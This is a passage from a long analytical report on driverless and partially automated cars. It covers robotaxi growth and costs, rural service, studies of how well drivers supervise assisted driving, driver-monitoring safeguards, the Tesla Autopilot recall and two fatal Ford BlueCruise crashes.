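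Later expansions add more possible trips than early ones. If two separate areas have k places each, each area allows k² trips, counting every pair of start and destination, for a total of 2k². Joined together, they allow (2k)², or 4k². Linking San José to San Francisco therefore adds more trips than the new suburbs alone would suggest, and joining up a whole region could change its travel fairly suddenly. This is the best reason to doubt a forecast that extends today's small shares in a straight line.

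Joining areas usually requires freeways, though, and a domain can also shrink. Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country in November 2026 after incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

How much coverage is enough depends on the rider. A car owner who wants a lift home from dinner may be satisfied if the service covers half of their trips. Someone who hopes to give up their car needs it to cover nearly all of them, because even a service that covers 99% of 1,000 trips a year leaves ten to arrange another way. Ten is manageable with a rental car, but with a hundred, most people would probably go back to owning a car.

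The two-track forecast's limit of a tenth of all miles is the clearest numerical test of this case. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. At 60,000 miles per robotaxi, a tenth of those miles would take 5.5 million vehicles in the United States alone, and Waymo's recall filings in November covered 4,488. To reach 5.5 million by itself, Waymo would have to double its fleet about ten times in nine years, or roughly once every ten and a half months. Trucks, private Level 4 cars and rival fleets would drive some of the miles, but the required growth is still very fast.

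Funding may limit expansion before the technology does. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Hong reports that Other Bets, the division of Google's parent Alphabet that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo could be making a profit in its older cities while losing money in new ones, but outsiders cannot tell because Alphabet does not report Waymo's results separately.

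The Waymo view is believable for large American cities by 2035 but much less so for travel as a whole. It could be right about most trips within Phoenix even if every part of the two-track forecast also came true.

### The objection from rural areas

Critics of the fleet model point out that much of the country may never have enough passengers to cover the cost of one, chiefly because of distance. Based on the state's ride count and the fleet figures above, California's robotaxis averaged about 24 rides a day each in September. Hubbard found that even there, 47.9% of the miles driven in the third quarter had no rider aboard.

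A rural county of 1,400 square miles where people expect a car within ten minutes would need at least ten cars, because a car travelling at 40 mph can come from at most 6.7 miles away and so covers about 140 square miles. If residents took 60 rides a day, each car would average six, a quarter of the California figure. Trips would be longer and fares higher, but a larger share of the driving would be without passengers.

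The area a car can cover grows with the square of the waiting time, so if passengers accept a wait of 30 minutes rather than 10, the service needs only a ninth as many cars to reach them. The fleet could then shrink to the three or four vehicles needed to provide 60 rides. That wait would suit someone with a hospital appointment booked the day before, but not a teenager who has missed the school bus. A county could also pay an operator to run the service, as governments already do for rural buses, and the subsidy would not have to cover a driver's wages.

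Defenders of the Waymo view can also accept that driverless fleets might never leave urban areas. About four-fifths of Americans live in those areas, which take up roughly 3% of the land, so a fleet confined to them could still serve most of the country's trips. Approval need not prevent expansion beyond them, since Waymo's approved domain in California already includes rural roads.

For people in the remaining fifth, a privately owned Level 4 car would be more useful than a taxi. It is parked at its owner's house, so it doesn't depend on having other passengers nearby or have to drive empty to collect someone. It would still need software that can handle a gravel road with no phone signal, and its owner would have to pay the equipment and upkeep costs that favour fleets. Until someone sells such a car, rural drivers who want automation will have to buy a system they must supervise.

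## Can people supervise a car that drives itself?

The safety of a supervised car depends heavily on whether its driver catches 99% of the software's failures or only 90%, and so far those percentages have been assumptions. To find out how well people supervise, researchers have filmed drivers in assisted cars for weeks at a time, staged hazards on test tracks and asked owners what they think their cars can do.

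### Why watching is harder than driving

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. A driver supervising an automated car has a similar job. If the system needs help once every 1,000 miles, a driver traveling at 60 mph has to step in about once every 17 hours.

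The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial control rooms. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including taking over in an emergency. But an operator who seldom takes control gets out of practice, and then has to act when something unusual is happening. Better automation makes this worse, because the operator practises less and has more reason to trust the machine. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) applies the same argument to drivers, who pay less attention as automation improves and become less able to resume control. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues consider this the largest problem in how vehicle automation divides work between person and machine.

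Drivers can stop supervising in two ways. Some try to watch the road but lose attention over time, as Mackworth's volunteers did. Others decide that the car is driving well and pick up a phone, which they can do as soon as the system is on. Boredom may matter less than the theory suggests. Halin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in mental workload between manual driving and Level 2.

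### A month with an assisted Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, worked with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two of the main on-road studies. The first, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 people from the Boston area who each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

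Analysts reviewed the video and marked when drivers were eating, grooming, holding a phone, pressing buttons or doing anything else that occupied their hands and eyes. They counted only driving on motorway-type roads at speeds above 25 mph, which left about 8,600 miles. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so Reagan and colleagues divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of time each group was distracted.

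| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: before both updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B: between the updates | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C: after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

The table shows that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it in the second half of the month, but groups A and B were distracted less often with it in the first half. Over the whole month, weighted by hours, group A was distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and group B about 11% and 12%. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), however, says all three groups were distracted more often with the system.

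These two groups also used the system very little. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving, roughly nine of which its members spent eating, grooming or doing similar things. Their distraction increased sharply between the two halves of the month, as Bainbridge's account would predict, but a few long episodes of eating or grooming could produce much of that increase.

Group C provides much better evidence because its nine drivers account for more than four-fifths of all the time with Pilot Assist. From the start, they were distracted for about a third of the time they used it, roughly twice as often as when they drove manually. In the first two weeks, a distraction with Pilot Assist on lasted 19 seconds on average, long enough to travel about 530 metres at the study's average speed. However, a distracted driver can still look at the road for most of that time, for example while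 holding a phone.

It is hard to say why group C behaved differently. The updates had made the automatic steering cut out less often, but the researchers had also started recruiting people who drove more on motorways. They had changed the training too, to emphasise the systems' benefits, while earlier groups had heard more about the limits. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that heavy motorway driving may lead people to rely on the system sooner. If so, the most frequent users supervise it less closely than other drivers do.

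An earlier Volvo result adds less evidence than it seems to. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports, in a correction to the original figures, that ten drivers, the same ones as in group A, were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In the later analysis, however, the factor of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in weeks 3 and 4, and the increase since the start is about tenfold. Both figures are based on less than four minutes of hands-free driving.

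### What Tesla drivers learned from their warnings

The second study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), analysed a month of driving by each of 14 people new to partial automation. The drivers used 2020 Tesla Model 3s with Autopilot, an older Level 2 system than FSD. In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, they received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles.

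At the time, Autopilot's only check on the driver's attention was a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. The first reminder was a small picture of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the car usually began to beep. Eventually it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

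Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders that did not escalate rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Warnings that escalated fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Someone looking only at the escalations would conclude that these drivers became far more attentive in a month.

But video of the seconds around the first reminders shows that by week 4, the drivers had both hands off the wheel for 33 percentage points more of that time than in week 1. The share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulders rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving. They still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel when a reminder came, but they took it off again a second sooner after the reminder stopped than they had in week 1.

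The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car. A driver who reads messages until the blue light flashes, nudges the wheel and returns to the phone can do so all day without triggering more than the first reminder. The sensor would record a correct response each time, even if the driver never looked at the road. In about 3% of the warnings, drivers moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands. The reminder also drew their eyes to the central screen, so they looked at the road only 56% of the time while it was showing, compared with 77% just before.

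The sensor also missed hands that were on the wheel. In 52% of the cases the analysts could judge, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared but wasn't turning it enough to register. The total of 3,858 warnings therefore overstates the number of lapses. The 26% rise, however, understates how much behaviour changed, because drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of warnings in week 1 but only 43% in week 4. Applied to the reminder rates, those shares imply that reminders with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles, while reminders with a hand on the wheel fell.

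Drivers can pay attention with their hands off the wheel, and Mueller and colleagues examined only the time around the warnings, so the drivers' attention over whole trips may have changed less. A few people can also dominate such a small sample. One of the 14 drivers had 12 of the 16 lockouts.

### Where drivers look

In other MIT research, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* measured where drivers were looking, using video from 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off in ordinary highway driving. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The most frequent and longest were towards the driver's lap or the centre of the dashboard and had nothing to do with driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, the time a car at 65 mph takes to travel 58 metres. Drivers also made fewer of the off-road glances that help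 with driving, such as those to check the traffic around them.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* studies 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to see whether their attention declines the longer Autopilot stays on. The owners began looking down more as soon as they switched it on, and their hands-free driving rose by 32%. Mackworth's kind of fatigue can't explain such a quick change. These drivers, like those in group C, seem to have decided they could do less.

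In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator. Participants kept their eyes on the road when driving manually. During automated driving, they looked for long periods at a tablet that displayed the car's status, even though they had no film to watch or messages to answer. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which drivers directed 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75% during manual driving. Level 3 permits drivers to look away, but if they did the same at Level 2, nobody would be watching the road for part of the trip.

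### Choosing to take over, and having to

Drivers often take over from a working system for ordinary reasons, such as leaving the motorway. Taking over is harder when the system suddenly hands back control, and harder still when it misses a hazard and gives no warning. Studies of takeovers that drivers choose to make therefore show little about how well drivers take over in an emergency.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses the largest recent collection, which consists mostly of ordinary driving and contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 car models. The cars had openpilot, add-on software that either drives the car or records while the factory system drives. Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued along the lane. When drivers braked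 or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. Not all of the remaining third were forced, because a driver can also cancel assistance with a button and brake afterwards.

Wang and Zhou measured danger by *time to collision*, the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing on the one ahead, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before.

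Slow reactions need not be the cause. If the gap is s and the closing speed is c, time to collision starts to rise only when the driver brakes harder than the car ahead by more than c²/s. In the example that is 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. Until the driver brakes that hard, time to collision keeps falling, even if the driver reacted at once. Wang and Zhou had no camera on the driver, so they can't tell which drivers reacted late and which had been watching throughout.

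Better evidence on takeovers that the car imposes comes from Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. Fourteen people who each drove a Cadillac equipped with it for a month had 265 such takeovers in 5,514 miles, or one every 21 miles. Drivers with a hand on the wheel took 1.8 seconds to resume steering, and those without took 2.4. At 65 mph, a car travels 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. After the alert, drivers looked at the road less and at the instruments more, apparently to find out what had happened, and took six seconds on average to start looking back at the road more. In most of these takeovers, the system continued to control the car's speed and keep it centred until the driver steered, so drivers had time to work out what was happening.

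Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers need. Wang and Zhou cite earlier work in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency. A design that allows five seconds would give most of them enough time, but some would need longer.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* describes experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable driver assistance on a test track. After half an hour, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the assisted car gave no warning and did not respond. In one comparison, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. They evidently expected the car to deal with the hazard.

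*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examines the complete drives of 54 of these participants and identifies three patterns of behaviour before the hazard appeared that could help predict who would crash. In related experiments, none of the drivers crashed when an automated car asked them to take over before the same event. That is encouraging for Level 3, but a Level 2 car can't warn the driver about a hazard it hasn't detected.

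### What owners think their cars can do

The test-track crashes involved a faulty *mental model*, the driver's idea of what the system can and cannot do. Owners have faulty models too. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022) describes a survey of regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Despite widespread warnings and widely publicised crashes, many treated their cars as fully self-driving, and they were more likely to eat or text with the system on.

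Drivers learn different habits from the three systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* explains that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while the other two require them to hold it almost all the time. A Super Cruise owner who sits with folded arms is using the system as General Motors intended, and could easily conclude that the car needs little supervision. The way a system responds to manual steering can also influence habits. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers whose systems switch off when they steer are less willing to touch the wheel in awkward situations.

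Many owners also believe that eating or using a phone is safer with assistance on, according to earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite. They may be right about any given moment, since a lapse in attention is less dangerous in a car that keeps its lane. But they could lose that benefit if they eat or use a phone much more often because assistance is on.

Product names probably make this worse. InsideEVs reported in *IIHS* that IIHS had found names such as Autopilot, Super Cruise and ProPILOT can give drivers the wrong impression. This fits the German complaints that led Tesla to sell its system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. But a survey of first impressions can't show how much a name still matters after a year of ownership and hundreds of trips. Drivers also see advertising and a salesperson's demonstration along with the name. The test-track drivers were told plainly what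 their system could not do and still crashed, so a more modest name may not help much once the car has performed well for months.

*Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (Reuters, July 2026) reported that transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features above mechanical faults as road risks. The survey collected professional opinions and didn't measure how often misuse causes harm.

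### Old cars, small samples and hidden risks

The cars in the two IIHS–MIT studies have changed a good deal since the data were collected. The journal version of *Finding windows of opportunity* appeared in May 2025, but its Teslas ran software from 2021 and 2022. The Volvo recordings date from November 2016 to May 2019. Tesla now uses the driver-facing camera these cars already had to check drivers' attention, though whether such safeguards work is a separate question. The Volvo study also covered only motorway-type roads, which carry about a third of American traffic, whereas FSD owners now supervise turns across oncoming cars. City driving gives supervisors more to do, which may keep them alert, but it also leaves them less time to correct a mistake.

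The volunteers knew that cameras were recording them, so they may have behaved better than usual. They were also borrowing a car with unfamiliar controls, and might have experimented more in one month than an owner would in the third year. These effects bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. With only 14 or 29 volunteers, the exact percentages could easily change in another sample. The finding that some people quickly start doing other things is more reliable, because it appears with different makes of car and in research on owners as well as borrowers.

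A larger gap is that these studies measured distraction, which is only one part of crash risk. If assistance doubled the share of time a driver is distracted, from 16% to 32%, but made each distracted second half as dangerous, the risk from distraction would not change. Only crash records can show whether people are safer with or without partial automation, which Reagan and colleagues accept is unclear.

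### The case that drivers supervise well enough

Drivers may look away mainly when they judge that little can go wrong. Morando found in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* that where drivers look depends closely on the situation, including whether they are following another car and how light it is. Someone who reads a message on an empty road and looks up when brake lights appear has divided their attention fairly sensibly. Reagan and colleagues agree that drivers tend to start such tasks when they see no threat, but add that the longer drivers look away, the more likely a threat is to appear unnoticed. Loveday (2021) reported on other IIHS data suggesting that Level 2 systems might even make drivers more aware.

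The best-known evidence for this view comes from Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, who recorded Tesla drivers over 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they reviewed 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and identified about 8,700 "tricky situations". Rei lists the results in *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of these situations and responded in time in another 4.5%. Reviewers classed the remaining 4.9% as "other" and found no slow or missed responses. Fridman and colleagues concluded that these drivers had kept their "functional vigilance".

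The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* objects that the researchers recruited many owners through Tesla forums, whose members might want the company to look good. Its author, Edward Niedermeyer, admits that his dealings with Fridman have affected his view, but the objection is reasonable. He also notes that the researchers thought Autopilot's frequent mistakes might have kept drivers alert. If that is correct, their result supports Bainbridge's irony, because drivers would be less alert with a better system that made fewer mistakes.

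The sampling is a more serious weakness, because Fridman and colleagues looked for tricky situations only around the moments when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver failed to notice a hazard and the car happened to get past it, Autopilot stayed on and the lapse wasn't counted. The study therefore can't show how often drivers should have taken over and didn't, though it does show that those who took over usually did so in good time.

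Wang and Zhou partly avoid this problem by comparing takeovers with similar approaches in which the driver left the system on. They used a model of human braking to predict how a person would have closed the gap. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more sharply than the model predicted. This suggests that at least some supervisors watch the gap and step in when the car handles it badly. People who install or log openpilot are probably keener than most drivers, so ordinary owners may supervise less well.

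These results are compatible with the test-track crashes, because drivers catch some kinds of failure much more easily than others. When a car brakes late behind a lorry, the driver grows uneasy over several seconds. The rubbish bag on the test track appeared suddenly, after the car had driven for half an hour without a mistake.

The difference matters more as software improves. Suppose a system fails 100 times in 100,000 miles, and 95 of the failures are obvious ones that the driver always catches. The other five are sudden, like the test-track hazard, and the driver misses 28% of them. The driver catches 98.6% of all failures and misses one about every 71,000 miles. If an update removes nine-tenths of the obvious failures and none of the sudden ones, the system will fail only 14 or 15 times in 100,000 miles and seem nearly seven times better. But a driver who stays just as attentive will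 now catch only about 90% of the failures, and will still miss one about every 71,000 miles.

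## Do safeguards keep drivers attentive?

Level 2 cars usually check whether the driver is paying attention and give a series of warnings if the driver seems not to be. Some systems also switch on only on certain roads. The value of these safeguards depends on how much they increase the share of system failures that drivers catch.

### Wheel sensors and cameras

The simplest check is the steering-wheel sensor from the Tesla study. It measures torque, or turning force, so it doesn't detect a hand resting lightly on the wheel or a driver looking elsewhere. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the sensor detected torque for 25 seconds of that time, about 1%. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives these figures in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free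 Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on two later crashes. The NTSB has pressed six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method.

A camera pointed at the driver's face measures attention more directly. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing, works out which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen or the central screen, and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the first alert came after five seconds. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, wants an alert after three seconds.

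Such a timer can miss a driver who looks away often but briefly. Euro NCAP therefore also expects an alert when glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A camera may also confuse looking at the road with looking at an object in front of it. Mind-wandering is even harder to detect because the driver's eyes stay on the road. In one of the test-track comparisons, 28% of drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, so even a perfect gaze camera would not have warned them.

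A gaze camera also cannot show that someone is fit to supervise. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old, who must still watch the road under the company's own terms. The drivers who most need such a system may be the least able to supervise it. Alcohol raises the same problem, and the NTSB wants all new cars to be able to detect drunk drivers. The US regulator has missed its legal deadline for requiring such technology.

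### Alerts, slowing down and lockout

When a check fails, most cars begin with a light or a message and then add warnings that are harder to ignore. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) sets a timetable. The car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or begin to slow down. If the driver still hasn't responded after 35 seconds, the car should be slowing down. It should also call for help and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

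At 70 mph, a car travels more than 300 metres in 10 seconds and about 1.1 kilometres in 35. The later steps therefore do not help a driver who is reading a short message. They are meant for one who has fallen ill, fallen asleep or decided to ignore the warnings. Slowing down is also risky, because other assisted cars may fail to detect a car that has stopped in a motorway lane.

Alerts also measure whether drivers respond, but responding is only loosely related to paying attention, as the Tesla drivers in the IIHS–MIT study showed. Lockout discourages drivers from ignoring alerts for long periods, but not from losing attention again after each alert.

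### Restriction to mapped roads

Ford's hands-free mode works only on roads the company has approved, which the car identifies using GPS. The NTSB considers this a good safeguard because it doesn't depend on drivers obeying the manual. The restriction keeps hands-free driving away from junctions and pedestrian crossings, where drivers would have to intervene more often.

The map limits where the car can drive hands-free, but hazards can still appear on approved roads. One of the Ford crashes happened in roadworks with narrowed lanes and a reduced speed limit, where hands-free mode was still available because the road was on the map. Approved roads also tend to be fast. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that Ford designed its cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when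 the car is travelling at 62 mph or more, because the sensors too often falsely detect stationary objects at longer distances. So even on an approved motorway, the driver has to watch for stopped cars.

The restriction also applies only to hands-free use. Drivers can switch on the hands-on version of BlueCruise on most roads with suitable lane markings, at speeds up to 113 mph.

### Steering shared with the driver

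Shared steering, which IIHS calls cooperative steering, gives the driver something to do, while the other safeguards monitor the driver or limit where the system works. If the driver steers slightly towards one side of the lane, a shared system stays on and allows the movement. Other systems stop centring the car, and the driver may have to switch them back on.

IIHS surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation in Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles. Only the Ford and Nissan systems shared the steering with the driver. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own make and said what they would do. In one video, the road was clear; in another, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer touched the lane line; and in a third, the pickup and trailer wove in and out of their lane.

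On the clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel. Owners with shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free when passing the steady pickup, and 48% less likely when passing the weaving one. They were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer away from the pickup.

These percentages are relative, so a 40% difference could mean 30 drivers in 100 instead of 50, or 3 instead of 5. The survey also recorded what people said they would do and did not observe them driving. Respondents who had just watched a trailer swerve had every reason to say they would take the wheel, even if they might not do so on the road.

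Each group in the comparison included one make that allows hands-free driving and one that requires hands on the wheel, so that difference is unlikely to explain the whole result. But people who choose a Tesla may differ from people who choose a Nissan in ways that affect the result. Most owners believed their system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did, so any effect probably comes from habit. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers get tired of switching the system back on.

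The NTSB cites engineering research that also found shared steering keeps drivers more engaged. Such a system keeps the car less precisely centered in its lane, and drivers who feel the car wander a little are less inclined to rely on the system. According to the NTSB, this benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. The wandering also makes shared steering harder to sell, because a buyer on a test drive may conclude that the car steers badly.

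### IIHS's safeguard ratings

IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024, covering 14 systems from nine brands. It rated the Teammate system in the Lexus LS acceptable, General Motors' Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems marginal, and the other 11 poor. The table counts the results in each area, using the ratings IIHS lists online.

| Area | What a system should do | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
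|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect eyes off the road and hands not ready to steer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | Give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then escalate by 20 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | Slow down within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lane changes | Wait for the driver to start or confirm each one | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
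| Restarting after a stop | Restart only after a short stop and if the driver is looking ahead | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Shared steering | Stay on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other safety features | Work only with seat belts fastened and emergency braking and lane-departure prevention on | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

IIHS's president, David Harkey, took some comfort in seeing that in each category at least one system did well, which meant the fixes already existed and some might need only a software update. His assessment is a little generous to driver monitoring, where the best rating was "acceptable", but the table supports his general point. Lexus Teammate gave two kinds of alert after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16, while seven other systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15.

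Of the 14 systems, Ford's two had the best driver monitoring and good reminders, but they got a poor overall rating, partly because drivers could use them with automatic emergency braking switched off. Super Cruise had poor monitoring but got a higher overall rating, marginal. So a buyer can't judge from the overall rating how well a car monitors its driver. The tests also measure whether a car gives an IIHS engineer the right warnings, and a good result doesn't show that ordinary owners pay more attention.

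Harkey expected rapid improvement, but the ratings can't yet show whether it happened, because in January 2026 the list still contained the same 14 systems, from the 2021 to 2024 model years. The two Tesla systems were rated on software from before the company's December 2023 recall, so their ratings can't be used to judge the cars Tesla sells now. Carmakers also have little reason to hurry, since a car can win IIHS's 2026 Top Safety Pick award without a safeguard rating, under the criteria in IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026).

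### The Autopilot recall

The main regulatory test of whether stronger alerts work began in August 2021, when NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot. Investigators examined roughly 1,000 crashes and found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

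On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, covering every model it had made with Autopilot. It conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". A software update made the alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. The update could also suspend drivers from using the feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention, as the electric-car news site Teslarati reported.

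NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists several concerns. There had been 20 relevant crashes in cars with the new software. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had sent out further updates that seemed to address the same problems but were not part of the recall.

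Twenty crashes among two million cars in about four months don't show that the recall failed, because the figure can't be compared with an earlier rate for the same amount of Autopilot driving. NHTSA's preliminary tests are more informative. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the camera could not see the driver, the agency found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update. This is a serious criticism of the update, but it applies only to that condition.

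By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This does not show whether their drivers became more attentive. More than two and a half years after opening the follow-up inquiry, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the government whether Tesla's safeguards work. He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos don't show how common this is among more than a million users, but they suggest that a car can keep going for at least a while with a sleeping driver, who should be the easiest kind of inattentive driver to detect.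 According to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026), European approval of FSD rests on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, so outsiders can't check the company's evidence.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's system already had the camera and the road restriction that the NTSB had urged other carmakers to adopt. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night within nine days of each other, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

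The first crash was in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Ford recorded where its driver was looking in the five seconds before the crash.

| Order | Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central screen | 1.4 |
| 2 | Road | 0.4 |
| 3 | Central screen | 1.6 |
| 4 | Road | 0.4 |
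| 5 | Central screen | 1.0 |
| 6 | Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for one second in total, too briefly to recognise the Honda as a hazard. But each glance at the road reset the alert timer, so the system classed him as attentive. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. After the second, about 270 metres before the impact, he evidently looked up and then went back to the screen.

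The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That exceeds Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds, but a two-second look at the road during that time would also have restarted Euro NCAP's count. A stricter system might have warned him once more, but he had already returned to the screen after two warnings.

The second crash was in Philadelphia on 3 March. The driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, and was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. She had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the camera system recorded her as looking through the windscreen, but it could not distinguish watching the road from looking at an object in her line of sight.

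In both cases, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and linked it to overreliance on the automation. Both cars had shared steering, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking, although it was on in both cars. It also criticised Ford for not requiring BlueCruise users to use the feature that adjusts speed to the posted limit. Even with that feature on, a driver could set the car to go 20 mph over the limit.

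Ford told CNN, in a report carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, which was about the system's design. The NTSB asked Ford to make new cars detect repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and alert drivers sooner. It also asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with Level 2 automation. Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously, but the NTSB can't compel Ford or NHTSA to act.

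NHTSA, which can order a recall, opened its own BlueCruise inquiry in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis covering 129,222 Mach-Es. NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending when the NTSB announced its findings on 31 March 2026, according to the Reuters reporter David Shepardson. Ford plans to introduce a Level 3 system in 2028, ArcaMax reports.

### Pressure to relax the checks

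The hands-free modes from Ford and General Motors monitor drivers with a camera instead of requiring them to hold the wheel. This is reasonable if the camera works well, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

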